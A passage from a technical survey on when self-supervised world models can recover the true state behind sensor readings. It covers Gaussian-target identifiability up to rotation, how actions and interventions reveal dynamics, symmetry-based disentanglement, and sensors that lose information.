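Making paired embeddings close is therefore the same as making each output correlate as strongly as possible across the pair.

To find the strongest possible correlation, we split each output into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. For a single bell-curve coordinate s, these parts are multiples of the Hermite polynomials, which start with s, (s² − 1)/√2 and (s³ − 3s)/√6. The polynomials each have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. Any function of s with mean 0 and finite variance is a weighted sum of them.

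The average effect of one step on the linear block is to multiply it by ρ. For the quadratic block,

E[s'² − 1 | s] = ρ²s² + (1 − ρ²) − 1 = ρ²(s² − 1)

so the step multiplies it by ρ². In general it multiplies a block of degree k by ρᵏ. With several coordinates, what counts is the total degree, so a product such as s₁s₂ also shrinks by ρ². Blocks of different degree stay uncorrelated across the pair. If wₖ is the share of an output's variance at degree k, its correlation across the pair is

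w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + … ≤ ρ

With ρ = 0.9, a linear feature keeps a correlation of 0.9 and adds 0.20 to the loss. A quadratic feature keeps 0.81 and adds 0.38, and a feature with half its variance in each part keeps 0.855 and adds 0.29. Because any distortion raises the loss, only a purely linear output reaches the minimum.

At the minimum, then, T(s) = Qs for some matrix Q. The outputs must have variance 1 and be uncorrelated, which forces Q to be a rotation, possibly with a reflection. Multiplying the world's law by Q gives

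z' = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) Qη

Rotated bell-curve noise is still bell-curve noise, so the learned state follows the same law as the true one. Klindt and colleagues checked the argument in Lean, a program that verifies proofs, but assumed some textbook results about Hermite polynomials.

These results are consistent with the relabelling proof. The relabelled worlds still fit every reading, but the assumptions exclude most of them because the state is no longer Gaussian or the noise is stronger in some places than in others. The assumptions don't exclude rotations, because a rotated Gaussian world is still Gaussian and has the same ρ.

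### The spiral

Both terms of the objective are necessary, and Klindt and colleagues have a neat example of why. Their spiral sensor turns each point of a two-dimensional state around the origin by an angle of π times its distance from the origin:

g(s) = R(π‖s‖) s

The spiral keeps each point at its original distance from the origin, and the Gaussian distribution of the states is the same in every direction, so the readings have exactly the same distribution as the states. An encoder that outputs the readings unchanged therefore satisfies the Gaussian requirement without undoing any of the spiral.

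The pairs reveal the distortion because their readings are further apart than their states. The distortion turns the state (1, 0) by 180°, giving a reading of (−1, 0), and turns its neighbour (1.1, 0) by 198°, giving a reading of about (−1.05, −0.34). The states are 0.1 apart, but their readings are 0.34 apart. The stretching is worse further out, where the readings for (2, 0) and (2.1, 0) are 0.65 apart. Undoing the spiral brings the paired readings closer together. With both terms, a small network recovered the true state with an R² of 0.989.

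Recovery also depends on how the loss terms are weighted. When the Gaussian penalty made up half of the loss, it overwhelmed the signal from the pairs, and recovery fell to about zero.

### Is only the Gaussian good enough?

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse. Within their class of worlds, if every best encoder is linear, then the state must be Gaussian. Take one coordinate in continuous time, with noise of constant strength K and long-run distribution p(s). The features φ that fade at a single rate λ satisfy

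(1/p) · d/ds [K p φ′] = −λφ

A linear guarantee requires s itself to be the slowest such feature. Setting φ = s gives K(log p)′ = −λs, and integrating gives log p(s) = −λs²/(2K) plus a constant, so p is a bell curve. For other distributions with this kind of spectrum, the slowest feature still preserves the order of the states but distorts their spacing.

This converse is about a learner that requires its outputs to be uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1. A second proof in the same paper, for smooth maps and very small steps, makes this limitation clear. With such small steps, the loss measures how much T stretches distances. Because T has to preserve the overall distribution, squeezing in one place requires stretching in another, and maps that preserve all distances stretch the least on average. This argument does not require a Gaussian, so a learner that knew the true distribution,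 whatever it was, and matched its embeddings to it would get the same guarantee. The practical advantage of the Gaussian is that matching the covariances is enough.

A bell-curve state is not sufficient for the main theorem either. Suppose a coordinate flips its sign at each step whenever it lies between −1 and 1, before the usual shrinking and noise. Its distribution is still a bell curve and its noise is still constant. But with ρ = 0.9, the linear feature's correlation between steps drops to about 0.54, while the quadratic feature's stays at 0.81 because squaring removes the sign. A learner that requires only unit variance would therefore keep the square. Klindt and colleagues, who credit Siddharth Ancha with pointing out such cases, reply that a continuous-time process with constant noise cannot jump like this. That defence is reasonable for two nearby video frames, but weaker for frames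 taken far apart.

### Near misses, and planning under a rotation

Real training never reaches the exact minimum. Let δ be the amount by which the loss exceeds the best possible value for embeddings with the same total variance, and let ε measure how far the outputs' covariances are from the required ones. With D = δ/(2ρ(1 − ρ)), some rotation Q satisfies

E‖T(s) − Qs‖² ≤ D + (ε + D)²

For a two-coordinate state with ρ = 0.9, the minimum loss is 0.4. If training ends with a loss 0.009 above this minimum, D is 0.05. With ε = 0.05, the bound is then 0.06, or 3% of the state's total variance of 2. Klindt and colleagues found that ε was easy to reduce in their runs and that most of the error came from δ.

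Zhang and colleagues prove that the remaining rotation is harmless for planning if the cost of a plan does not change when the state rotates. Planning in the learned coordinates then gives the same best actions and the same cost as planning in the true ones. Distance to a goal meets this condition if the goal rotates along with the state, but a cost on one joint does not. Suppose the learned coordinates are 45° mixtures of the two joint angles, and an engineer who wants to keep the elbow straight penalizes the square of the second coordinate. The planner then penalizes (θ₁ − θ₂)²/2, which is zero whenever the two angles are equal, however far the elbow bends. The theorem also assumes that the planner knows what actions do in the learned coordinates, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a separate problem.

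*DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that has to slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one learned coordinate mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife. This mixing is a rotation of the coordinates, which cannot be detected from the distribution of the embeddings. The paper therefore adds the assumption that each coordinate of the state affects a different set of sensor readings, called its "footprint".

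For example, if one coordinate affects readings 1 to 3 and another affects readings 3 to 5, there are six links between coordinates and readings. Any rotation that mixes the two makes both new coordinates affect all five readings, which gives ten links. If no effects happen to cancel, the rotation with the fewest links recovers the true coordinates up to order and sign. Footprints may overlap, or one may even contain another. But a coordinate's footprint includes every reading it can affect in *some* state. Two blocks that can each slide anywhere on a table would have the same footprint on a camera's raw pixels, so the condition would fail.

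### From 4,096 dimensions to a two-joint arm

To test the theorem at scale, Klindt and colleagues simulated Gaussian worlds with 2 to 4,096 coordinates and scrambled them with a nonlinear network. A linear probe on the raw readings reached an R² of roughly 0.72 to 0.78. On the learned embeddings, the R² exceeded 0.999 for every world size up to 2,048 coordinates.

With 4,096 outputs, the score dropped to 0.66 because each training batch contained only 256 examples, too few to estimate the outputs' covariances. Batches of 1,024 restored it to 0.9994. The encoder's architecture mirrored the scrambling network's, so the encoder was certain to be able to represent a solution. The experiment therefore shows that training can find that solution, but not whether an ordinary network could undo a camera's distortion equally well.

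The arm experiment used 64 × 64 pixel images of the simulated arm Reacher, and the state was only the two joint angles. In one condition, the researchers drew 100,000 pairs of poses directly from a Gaussian world, as if the arm were making a random walk. R² rose from 0.67 at ρ = 0.3 to 0.95 at ρ = 0.9 and above. In the other condition, they took pairs of frames 1 to 64 steps apart from the recordings Maes and colleagues used, which show a trained policy reaching for targets. There, R² never exceeded about 0.5.

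These figures measure how much of the variation in the *embedding* the true angles explain, which is the reverse of the usual recovery score. The two scores agree for the random-walk data but not for the trajectories. At 8 steps apart, where the reverse score peaked at 0.50, a linear probe on the embedding recovered the shoulder angle with an R² of 0.80 and the wrist angle (the second joint) with 0.78. The embedding captured most of the information about the angles, but it also had a good deal of curvature.

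The result fits the converse, but it can't show that non-Gaussian states caused it, because the trajectories violate several assumptions at once. Neither angle had a Gaussian distribution. About 14% of the shoulder angles were more than half a turn from zero, where the picture is the same as it would be one full turn away. The probes were also scored on Gaussian-distributed poses in both conditions, which favours the random-walk encoder.

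The joints also changed at different speeds. This matters because the theorem needs every linear feature to outlast every quadratic one. If the shoulder's correlation, squared, is higher than the wrist's correlation, then a quadratic function of the shoulder angle can take the place of the wrist. The published correlations allow a rough check:

| Steps between frames | Shoulder correlation, squared | Wrist correlation | R² for the wrist angle |
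|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.998 | 0.996 | 0.01 |
| 4 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.43 |
| 8 | 0.984 | 0.982 | 0.78 |
| 16 | 0.962 | 0.963 | 0.87 |
| 32 | 0.920 | 0.928 | 0.81 |

Wrist recovery peaks at 16 steps, the first spacing at which the wrist comes out ahead. The margins are tiny and the rule strictly applies only to Gaussian states, so this is suggestive at best. Still, it makes unequal speeds a serious rival explanation. In a separate simulation that varied only the shape of the state's distribution, recovery was best for a Gaussian, but with LeJEPA's penalty it stayed high for a broad range of other shapes.

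Klindt and colleagues then drew straight lines in embedding space between 30 pairs of start and goal pictures, and found the closest real picture to each point along each line. The arm's resulting path through joint space was about as short as a straight line with the random-walk encoder, but longer with the trajectory encoder. This supports the geometry behind the planning theorem, although the test involved no motor commands. For pretraining, they recommend exploration that resembles a random walk.

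Nobody knows the true state behind a natural photograph, so the researchers used ImageNet-X, a set of human annotations of factors such as pose, colour and background, and measured how accurately a linear probe could predict each factor. On the nine factors with enough examples, LeJEPA averaged 67.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Two other methods trained on the same images, DINO and iBOT, reached 58.9% and 62.8%, and an untrained network reached 54.5%. LeJEPA's lead is weak evidence for the theorem, because its accuracy was only 60.5% for pose and 59.4% for background, and because reducing every encoder to 64 dimensions discarded proportionally more of what DINO and iBOT had learned.

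The theorem also requires the embedding to have exactly as many coordinates as the state, but nobody knows that number for a photograph. *The SIGReg Objective as Variational Free Energy* (2026) lists the usual case, in which the embedding is much larger than the state, as an open problem. In simulations with an eight-coordinate state, Klindt and colleagues found that a four-coordinate embedding recovered about half of the state, while embeddings with 8 to 16 coordinates recovered almost 99%. With the two-coordinate spiral, however, the extra coordinates became nonlinear functions of the state.

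### Could anyone tell whether the state is Gaussian?

Klindt and colleagues concede that whether real states are Gaussian is "unknowable from observations alone". They give two reasons to expect it, which they describe as arguments rather than evidence. A Gaussian assumes the least for a given mean and variance, and quantities that matter for a task are often sums of many small influences, which tend to be Gaussian. An angle is not much like such a sum if a joint limit cuts off its range or a policy keeps it near two positions.

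The relabelling proof shows why the readings can't determine which scale is correct. If an elbow's movement is a perfect Gaussian world on some warped scale but not in degrees, LeJEPA will recover the warped scale, and every reading will be consistent with it.

An observer can, however, tell from the readings that no such scale exists. Relabelling the state does not change how much correlation a feature keeps across a pair, since the feature still takes the same values on the same readings. In a Gaussian world with two coordinates and ρ = 0.9, two features keep a correlation of 0.9 and the next best keep 0.81. If the world is instead a single joint that wanders evenly around a full circle, and cos θ and sin θ keep 0.9, the next best features, cos 2θ and sin 2θ, keep 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. Because these correlations differ, no relabelling can turn one world into the other.

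A different target helps with circles. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (Nicollier, Meinhardt-Llopis and colleagues, 2026) extends the theorem to curved state spaces such as spheres. If the state is spread evenly over a sphere and the learner spreads its embeddings evenly over the same kind of sphere, every best encoder again recovers the state up to a rotation or reflection. The angles of an arm with two freely turning joints form a torus, the surface of a ring, because each angle returns to its start after a full turn. In the paper's experiments, targets with the right shape gave better linear recovery when training succeeded, and targets with the wrong shape distorted the state. The designer therefore needs to know the shape of the state space before training starts.

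Manring and Huang make nearly the opposite assumption about the state and do not use the order of the readings. They assume independent factors whose distribution has a kink, such as the sharp peak of the Laplace distribution, and a sensor so smooth that a power series describes it exactly around every point. A map this smooth can't create or remove a kink, so the kinks in the data show where the original axes were. If the learner knows the factors' distribution, the data determine the factors up to order, sign and a shift. The guarantee is more fragile in practice, because smooth networks can come arbitrarily close to maps that scramble the factors on any bounded region.

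## What actions reveal that watching does not

A spring pulls a cart halfway back to the centre of its track at every step, and a push a moves it by 0.3a. Apart from random jostling, its position s follows

s' = 0.5s + 0.3a

In the recordings, the operator always pushes outwards by an amount equal to the cart's position, so a = s and every step follows s' = 0.8s. A world with a weaker spring and pushes that do nothing fits these recordings equally well. So does s' = 0.2s + 0.6a, in which pushes are twice as strong, or any other pair of coefficients that add up to 0.8.

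The rules make different predictions once the operator breaks the habit. With the cart at s = 1 and no push, the true rule predicts 0.5, while the rule in which pushes have no effect predicts 0.8. More recordings of the same habit won't show which is right, because the operator always pushed the cart at s = 1, but a few trials without a push would. The ambiguity doesn't come from the sensor, since the learner in this example sees s directly. It doesn't come from relabelling either, because relabelled models make the same predictions for every action, including those nobody has tried.

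### Recovering the state and the effects together

In their paper on controlled models, Zhang and colleagues ask when a learner can recover both the state behind an unknown sensor and the effects of actions on it. They assume that the sensor is invertible and that the dynamics are linear:

s' = As + Ba + ξ

Here A and B are matrices, and ξ is Gaussian noise that does not depend on the state or the action. The states follow the same standard Gaussian distribution at every step. The behaviour policy may depend on the state, but state and action must be jointly Gaussian. In effect, the operator's action is a linear function of the state plus Gaussian noise.

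The learner trains an encoder h and a predictor F, which receives the action, to minimize

E‖h(x') − F(h(x), a)‖²

while the encodings keep a standard bell-curve distribution. F has to be continuous and flexible enough to make the best possible prediction.

Whether this works depends on two margins. The *representation margin* concerns the part of the next state that one can predict from the current state and action, As + Ba. Let λ be the share of variance that is predictable along each principal direction of this part. The margin is

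λ_min − (λ_max)²

If the shares are 0.6 and 0.5, the margin is 0.5 − 0.36 = 0.14. If they are 0.6 and 0.3, it is −0.06.

The proof uses the same split into linear, quadratic and higher parts as the passive Gaussian theorem. A quadratic function of the most predictable coordinate has a predictable share of 0.6², or 0.36, and no other nonlinear feature does better. If the least predictable linear direction has a share above 0.36, replacing any linear feature with a nonlinear one lowers the encoder's predictability. The best encoder is therefore linear and, as in the passive case, a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

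Knowing the actions can help with this step too. For a coordinate that follows s' = 0.1s + 0.7a plus noise, where a is a random push with variance 1, the current state alone predicts only 1% of the variance in the next value. The state and the push together predict 50%. A coordinate that barely depends on its past can therefore still be recoverable if the actions are known.

The *action margin* is the variance that remains in the actions once the state is known, measured in the direction where they vary least. It is zero for the operator with a = s. If it is positive, the data cover every combination of state and action, however thinly, so a continuous predictor that is correct on the data is correct everywhere.

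If both margins are positive, every best model satisfies h(g(s)) = Qs for some rotation Q, and its predictor is the true law rewritten in the rotated coordinates. Zhang and colleagues also show that if training stops early, the error in the recovered state is at most a constant times the encoder's excess loss divided by the representation margin. When that margin is small, even a small excess loss can leave a large error. The predictor's error adds to this.

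### Small errors on familiar actions

A positive action margin can still be tiny. Suppose the operator now follows

a = √(1 − σ²) s + ση

where η is bell-curve noise with variance 1. The action margin is σ². With σ = 0.1, the operator almost always pushes by nearly the same amount at a given position.

In the cart's world, the best model in which pushes do nothing predicts about 0.7985s. On the operator's own actions, its mean squared error is only 0.3² × 0.1² = 0.0009 higher than that of the true rule. If the jostling keeps the variance of the positions at 1, it contributes an unavoidable error of about 0.36, so an extra 0.0009 is easy to miss. If the actions instead varied with variance 1 around the same average at each position, the excess error would be 0.3² = 0.09, 100 times larger.

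Zhang and colleagues prove more generally that, for any δ, some predictor with excess error δ on familiar actions has an error of δ/σ² on the wider range of actions. This multiplies δ by 4 at σ = 0.5, by 25 at σ = 0.2 and by 100 at σ = 0.1. At σ = 0 the error has no limit, because two predictors can give identical results on the recordings and differ by any amount elsewhere.

The theorem shows only that such a predictor exists, and a training run might produce a better one. But the problem also arises in ordinary regression with a known state, where the variance of the estimated effect of an action is proportional to 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the learner therefore needs about 100 times as many recordings for the same precision.

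The researchers tested these claims in simulated worlds with two-dimensional states, readings and actions. Four sensors distorted the state, one with a spiral and the others with parabolic or wavy bends. Each training run used 100,000 steps, and every setting had five runs per sensor.

In one experiment, actions were purely random, and the predictable share of the weaker direction was raised from 0.1 to 0.6 while that of the other direction stayed at 0.6. Errors in both the state and the dynamics fell smoothly as the weaker direction became more predictable, with no jump at 0.36, where the representation margin turns positive. A positive margin is therefore sufficient but apparently not necessary. One plausible reason is that the learner's outputs have to follow a bell curve, which the square of a coordinate does not.

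The other experiment varied σ from 0 to 1 without changing the overall distribution of actions. At σ = 0, the model predicted accurately for the policy's own actions but poorly for a fixed set of test actions with a standard deviation of 2. It also learned the separate effects of state and action incorrectly, much as in the cart example. Both the test predictions and the learned effects improved as σ grew, while the error in the recovered state stayed low. Keeping the distribution of states fixed required slightly more noise in the dynamics as σ grew, but this should have made learning harder, so it doesn't explain the improvement.

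Zhang and colleagues then gave the models to a planner that started at the origin and could choose among 210 plans. Each plan repeated one push six times, in one of 30 directions and at one of seven strengths. The planner picked the plan whose predicted endpoint was closest to the encoding of a goal reading. Every goal was the true endpoint of one of the plans, so a perfect model would have had no error. The average distance from the goal fell sharply as σ increased and was almost zero with wide coverage. Errors were probably so large at low coverage because the strict habit prescribes no push at the origin, so every plan that moved the state departed from it.

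The assumptions are hard to meet outside simulations. A camera often misses part of the state, and contact between objects is far from linear. The Gaussian policy is also restrictive, because it makes actions vary equally in every state. A human driver might steer freely on an empty road but never towards a cliff, so the recordings would show high average variation in steering but no examples of steering towards the cliff. Klindt and colleagues suggest that actions might help to relax the Gaussian assumption about the state. A learner that has to infer the action from two successive encodings can't give every reading the same encoding, so it may not need a Gaussian target to prevent this.

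### Actions never taken and causes never recorded

Varying the actions does not always reveal their effects. In *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, Yu (2026) proves that recordings can fail to determine the effects of actions for two separate reasons, and gives a small example of each.

Watching can leave an action's effect unknown simply because nobody took the action. If the operator always chooses action 0 and sees outcome 0, the recordings are consistent with action 1 leading to either outcome 0 or outcome 1.

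The other reason is that a hidden cause can produce both the action and the outcome. In a concrete version of Yu's example, an operator pulls a drawer half the time, and it opens exactly when the operator pulls. Pulling may open the drawer, or a timer may release it half the time, so that it springs open by itself, with the operator pulling whenever the timer clicks. A camera without a microphone records the same thing in both cases. If a robot pulls at a moment of its own choosing, the drawer always opens if pulling is the cause, but only half the time if the timer is.

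Both actions are common in these recordings, so more coverage of the same kind would not help. Zhang and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the reading reveals the full state and that the noise is independent of the action. Yu lists three conditions that must hold before a learner can treat the recorded frequencies of outcomes as effects of the actions. First, every action being evaluated must have occurred in the situation in question. Second, once the recorded history is known, the choice of action must carry no further information about what each action would have led to. Third, the recorded outcome must be the one that the action itself produces. Kori and Russo give the same conditions for a learned state, and note that randomizing the actions satisfies the second. If the actions here were chosen at random, they would not depend on the timer.

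In another of Yu's examples, the demonstrator always takes action 0, which gives a reward of 1/2. Action 1 gives 1 in one possible world and 0 in the other. The recordings are the same in both worlds, so a learner that has only the recordings must behave the same way in both. If it takes action 1 with probability p, it loses (1 − p)/2 in the good world and p/2 in the bad one, so its worst loss is at least 1/4. A learner that copies the demonstrator can lose 1/2. A single trial of action 1 identifies the world and removes the loss. Intervention helps unusually much here because there are only two possible worlds and the outcomes contain no noise.

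Predicting the future does not by itself separate habit from effect. Some robot controllers, called world-action models, first predict what will happen next and then infer the action that goes with it. Yu proves that if such a model fits the demonstrations perfectly and samples from its predictions faithfully, it simply reproduces the demonstrator's choices. For example, suppose that the operator pulls 90% of the time and the drawer opens half the time whether or not anyone pulls. Asked which action goes with an open drawer, the model will answer "pull" with probability 0.9, although pulling is useless. The habit can be divided out:

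p(open | pull) = p(open) · p(pull | open) / p(pull) = 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.9 = 0.5

The same sum for not pulling also gives 0.5, so the model contains the information that pulling is useless. To use that information, a controller has to fix each candidate action and compare the outcomes. This comparison does not solve the hidden-cause problem.

Demonstrations reveal more about how the demonstrator chooses actions than about what those actions do. *CausalWAM* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a preference for sparse connections lets a learner find which hidden variables the recorded actions depend on, without interventions. Knowing these variables can stop a robot from reacting to irrelevant parts of the scene, but it does not establish the effects of the actions.

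### Equal pushes as a ruler

Even if a learner has tried every action everywhere and no hidden causes remain, the scale of the track is still undetermined, as the relabelling proof showed with another cart, whose pushes move it by exactly a. Assuming that a given push moves the cart equally far wherever it starts can remove most of this ambiguity. Let φ(s) be the learner's continuous, invertible scale for the position.

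If the only available push has length 1, the scale must satisfy

φ(s + 1) = φ(s) + c

for some fixed c. An even scale does this, but so does φ(s) = s + 0.1 sin(2πs). It places the positions 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 at 0, 0.35, 0.5, 0.65 and 1, and repeats the same distortion over every later unit. A unit push always adds exactly 1, so the learner has no reason to reject this scale. In general,

φ(s) = cs + p(s)

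where p is any function that repeats with period 1 and leaves φ invertible.

A second push, of length √2, must also move the cart by a fixed amount on the learner's scale, so it changes p by a fixed amount. That amount must be zero, because otherwise repeated pushes would make p grow without limit, and a continuous periodic function is bounded. So p also repeats with period √2.

Combining pushes in both directions can move the cart by much smaller distances. Two pushes of √2 back and three unit pushes forward move it by 3 − 2√2, or about 0.17. Twelve back and 17 forward move it by about 0.03, and 70 back and 99 forward by about 0.005. Since p repeats after each of these distances, and they get as small as we like, a continuous p must be constant. This leaves φ(s) = cs + b, so only the unit of length, the direction and the origin remain undetermined.

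The argument requires the learner's labels to vary continuously with position. Otherwise, the learner could label each position m + n√2 that the pushes reach from 0 as m + n√3. Each push would still change the label by a fixed amount, but the position 99 − 70√2, which is about 0.005 from the origin, would get the label 99 − 70√3, or about −22.2.

An irrational number is not strictly necessary. With pushes of 1 and 1.41, the smallest combined move is 0.01, so a warp could still repeat every 0.01. But because φ must preserve order, such a warp can displace a position by at most 0.01. Pushes of 1 and 1.5 are much less useful because they allow warps that repeat every half unit.

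Ahuja, Hartford and Bengio (2021), in *Properties from Mechanisms*, prove a general theorem that covers this case. Suppose that the learner knows the rule m by which the state changes, but not the invertible sensor. If T translates true states into learned ones, both descriptions predict the same readings exactly when

T(m(s)) = m(T(s))

Translating with T before the change must give the same result as translating after it. If the learner knows several rules and when each one applies, T has to pass this test for all of them, which is why adding the √2 push helped. In a still scene, every invertible T passes because nothing changes.

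A learner that knows only what kind of rules to expect faces a further ambiguity, which Ahuja and colleagues call *imitation*, because a translation can turn one allowed rule into another. For example, a learner that knows the length of each push in metres can recover the cart's position up to the choice of origin, but one that knows only that each push has some fixed length can't distinguish metres from inches.

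### Symmetries

The equal-push assumption is an example of a symmetry. In 2018, Higgins and colleagues proposed defining a disentangled representation in terms of an environment's symmetries, meaning changes that can be combined and undone, such as moving left or rotating. If these changes fall into independent families, such as horizontal and vertical moves, each family should affect only its own part of the representation.

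*Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Garcia-Ortiz and Filliat, 2019) proves that a learner can't work out from unordered still images how actions change an environment. In one world, an action might cycle an agent's colour from red to green to blue, and in another from red to blue to green. Both worlds produce the same collection of images. To tell them apart, a learner needs transitions, each consisting of an image, an action and the next image.

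One example is a disc that moves left, right, up or down on a plane and reappears at the opposite side when it crosses an edge. A network trained on still pictures recovered the disc's two position coordinates up to scale, although no theorem guarantees this. But the result contained no information about what the four actions did. A second network, trained on transitions, approximately learned the moves and the wrap-around.

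They also wanted each action to have a linear effect on the representation. Two numbers are not enough for this because both positions are cyclic, but four are enough if each position becomes a point on its own circle and each move rotates one circle. A network trained on still pictures used only two of the four numbers, whereas one trained on transitions used all four. But the researchers had fixed in advance which pair of numbers each action could change, so the experiment shows that a network can find the circles when it is given which actions belong together.

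High-level actions such as moves and rotations often correspond to symmetries, but not all actions do. For example, no action can bring back an item that has been eaten. Later work has used symmetries in richer settings. *Learning Abstract World Models with a Group-Structured Latent Space* (2025) builds the symmetry structure into a world model's internal state. *MIRROR* (2026) works from recorded robot data and looks for changes that affect observations and actions together. After compressing the images, it learns one set of coordinates for observations and another for actions, and requires the symmetries to act on both through fixed linear rules. The form of the symmetry is still assumed rather than learned from the data.

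### Interventions with unknown targets

A robot in a kitchen can press, pull and push things without knowing which facts about the world each action changes. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues showed in *BISCUIT* (2023) that it may not need to know this in advance. They assume that each variable in the state changes in one of two ways, depending on whether the robot interacts with it. The learner sees the pictures and the actions but has to work out which variables each action affects.

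A learner can use the two-way switch to detect a rotation, which the passive Gaussian theorem leaves undetermined. Suppose that interacting with a variable raises its average from 0 to 1, and that both variables have equal Gaussian noise. Depending on the action, the averages are (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1), so each coordinate has two possible averages. After a 45° rotation, the first coordinate can average 0, 0.71 or 1.41, and the second can average −0.71, 0 or 0.71. A single on-off switch can't produce three averages, so the learner can reject the rotated coordinates.

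The robot must affect each variable at some steps but not others, and no two variables may be affected at exactly the same steps or at exactly opposite ones. If the robot always opens the microwave and moves the plate in the same step, it can't separate the two. Each variable has a code, with a 1 for each action that affects it and a 0 for each action that doesn't. Four actions give 16 possible codes. Leaving out 0000 and 1111, and keeping one of each opposite pair, leaves seven codes, enough for seven variables. In general, K variables need as few as ⌊log₂K⌋ + 2 actions, where the brackets mean rounding down, if the robot's influence does not depend on the previous state. If it does, the number can be much larger.

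The interactions must also either change the shape of a variable's distribution, such as its spread, or have effects that depend on the previous state in sufficiently different ways for different variables. Lippe and colleagues argue that moving objects usually meet the second condition, because the effect of a collision depends on each object's own position and speed. If all the conditions hold, the learner recovers every variable, up to their order and a separate invertible transformation of each. In experiments on three robot-inspired datasets, including a realistic simulated kitchen, their method identified the variables better than earlier methods did.

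This result and the two-push argument solve different parts of the problem. Switches can show which coordinate belongs to the microwave door, but they leave its scale warped. Equal pushes give a coordinate an even scale only if their effects are in fact equal. An engineer who wants the door's angle in degrees needs both kinds of information, or a direct measurement of the angle.

The number of interventions a learner needs depends heavily on the setting. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) summarizes a 2023 result that, for linear models without time, one perfect intervention on each variable is sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. A perfect intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes. Later work extended this result to nonlinear sensors, unknown targets and interventions that change a variable's behaviour without cutting it off. Lippe and colleagues can use fewer distinct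 actions because one action may switch several variables at once, and each variable only needs its own pattern of switches.

Other theorems replace the switches with different restrictions. The proof in *World Action Verifier* (2026) relies on an earlier result about sparse dynamics. If each variable depends on only a few others and a few actions, in a suitable pattern, the learner can recover the variables, except for their order and a separate warp of each one. Under further conditions, the learner can then infer an action from the changes in only part of the state.

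In *Towards Generalizable Reinforcement Learning via Causality-Guided Self-Adaptive Representations*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024) apply similar theory to agents that move between tasks. Their model has separate factors for changes in the dynamics, the observations and the rewards. In a video game, a new background colour would alter only the observation factor, so the agent could keep what it knows about movement. They prove that the learner can recover these factors when the dynamics are linear, provided it has already identified the state and knows where it starts. For nonlinear dynamics, they report experiments but no proof.

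Researchers still use the interventional approach. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (2026) uses interventions to learn causal structure from pixels, and *Do-JEPA* (2026) applies them to latent world models.

### What unlimited experiments leave open

The assumption of equal pushes can be false without any reading ever contradicting it. Suppose that a push of strength a multiplies the cart's distance from a wall by 1.1 to the power a. A unit push moves it from 1 m to 1.1 m, but from 10 m to 11 m. On a logarithmic scale, a push of any given strength, including √2, shifts the cart by the same amount wherever it starts. A learner that assumes equal pushes will therefore recover the logarithm of the distance. Ahuja and colleagues give an example of imitation that also relies on logarithms turning multiplication into addition.

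In other worlds, experiments can refute the assumption that every action is a move of fixed length. Moves of fixed length give the same result in either order. If one action adds 1 to the cart's position and another doubles it, the order matters. Starting from 3, the cart ends at 8 if it adds first and at 7 if it doubles first. No relabelling can make both actions into moves of fixed length, and the readings will show this. Even if the order makes no difference, the scale may be uneven, as the logarithmic cart shows. A tape measure would reveal the unevenness, but only to someone who already trusts that its markings are evenly spaced.

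Some parts of the world don't respond to anything the learner does. A robot can move a lamp, but not the sun or the clouds. If the brightness of its pictures depends on both the sun and the clouds, the robot can't separate their effects by changing one of them. It can only watch them, so it needs assumptions like those in the passive theorems, such as that the sun and the clouds change at different speeds.

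## States that look the same, and choosing what to observe next

Most of the theorems so far assume an invertible sensor, but many real sensors lose information. For example, the lamp on the robot arm's hand looks the same in two poses that differ at the elbow, so no decoder can recover the pose from that one picture. This ambiguity matters only if the learner's task depends on the elbow, in which case earlier readings or a well-chosen next movement may resolve it.

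### What a sensor leaves out

Jiao, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Aware Identifiability*, group states by the readings they produce. Two states s₁ and s₂ belong to the same class when

p(x | s₁) = p(x | s₂) for every possible reading x

The set of these classes is the *observation quotient*. For the lamp, the poses (0°, 90°) and (90°, −90°) form one class. Each fully stretched pose is alone in its class, because no other pose puts the lamp in the same place. When the arm folds back on itself, every shoulder angle puts the lamp at (0, 0), so this class contains infinitely many poses.

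A task assigns a correct answer h(s) to each state. The sensor can support the task only if states in the same class always have the same answer. "Is the hand above the cup?" meets this condition, but "Where will the hand go if the elbow turns by 90°?" doesn't, because the two poses give different answers. When the condition holds, one reading is enough if the sensor is exact, but many may be necessary if it is noisy.

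Jiao and colleagues describe the condition as standard and use it for diagnosis. They divide a system's errors into four parts, which come from the sensor, too few readings, the encoder and the learner. A simulation with two hidden coins, A and B, shows the difference between a noisy sensor and a blind one. The sensor reports coin A correctly 80% of the time and is unaffected by coin B. The best guess about A is wrong 20% of the time after one reading, and about 5 times in 100 million after 64 readings. For B, the error rate stays at 50% however many readings there are. A guess about both coins together is wrong 60% of the time after one reading, and more readings can never bring that below 50%.

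Larger models don't help with coin B either. With 16 readings, making the learner more flexible reduced its error on A from 50% to 0.4%, but its error on B did not change. Then the researchers added a second sensor that reports B correctly 80% of the time. The error on B was then 20% with either one or two readings, because the learner has to guess when two reports conflict. It fell to 10% with four readings and 3% with eight.

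The error rate a blind spot causes also depends on how likely each outcome is. If coin B lands heads 90% of the time, someone who always guesses heads without seeing it is wrong only 10% of the time. A low error rate is therefore weak evidence that a sensor can detect something.

States can also be *almost* indistinguishable. In another simulation, one reading shows x + v and another shows v + α sin x, each with some noise. The learner has to estimate x, while v is a nuisance such as the brightness of the room. If α is 0, the learner can measure v from the second reading and subtract it from the first. As α approaches 1, changes in x and v affect the two readings in nearly the same way, so the subtraction removes most of x too. Near x = 0.4, the learner needs 64 times as many readings for the same precision when α is 0.95 as when it is 0. An engineer who tested the sensor in a room of known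 brightness would not notice the problem.

### How history separates states

Four rooms, numbered clockwise, form a ring, and their walls are red, blue, red and green in that order. A robot that sees only the colour of its room can't tell room 1 from room 3. If it moves one room clockwise and sees blue, it started in room 1 and is now in room 2. If it sees green, it started in room 3 and is now in room 4.

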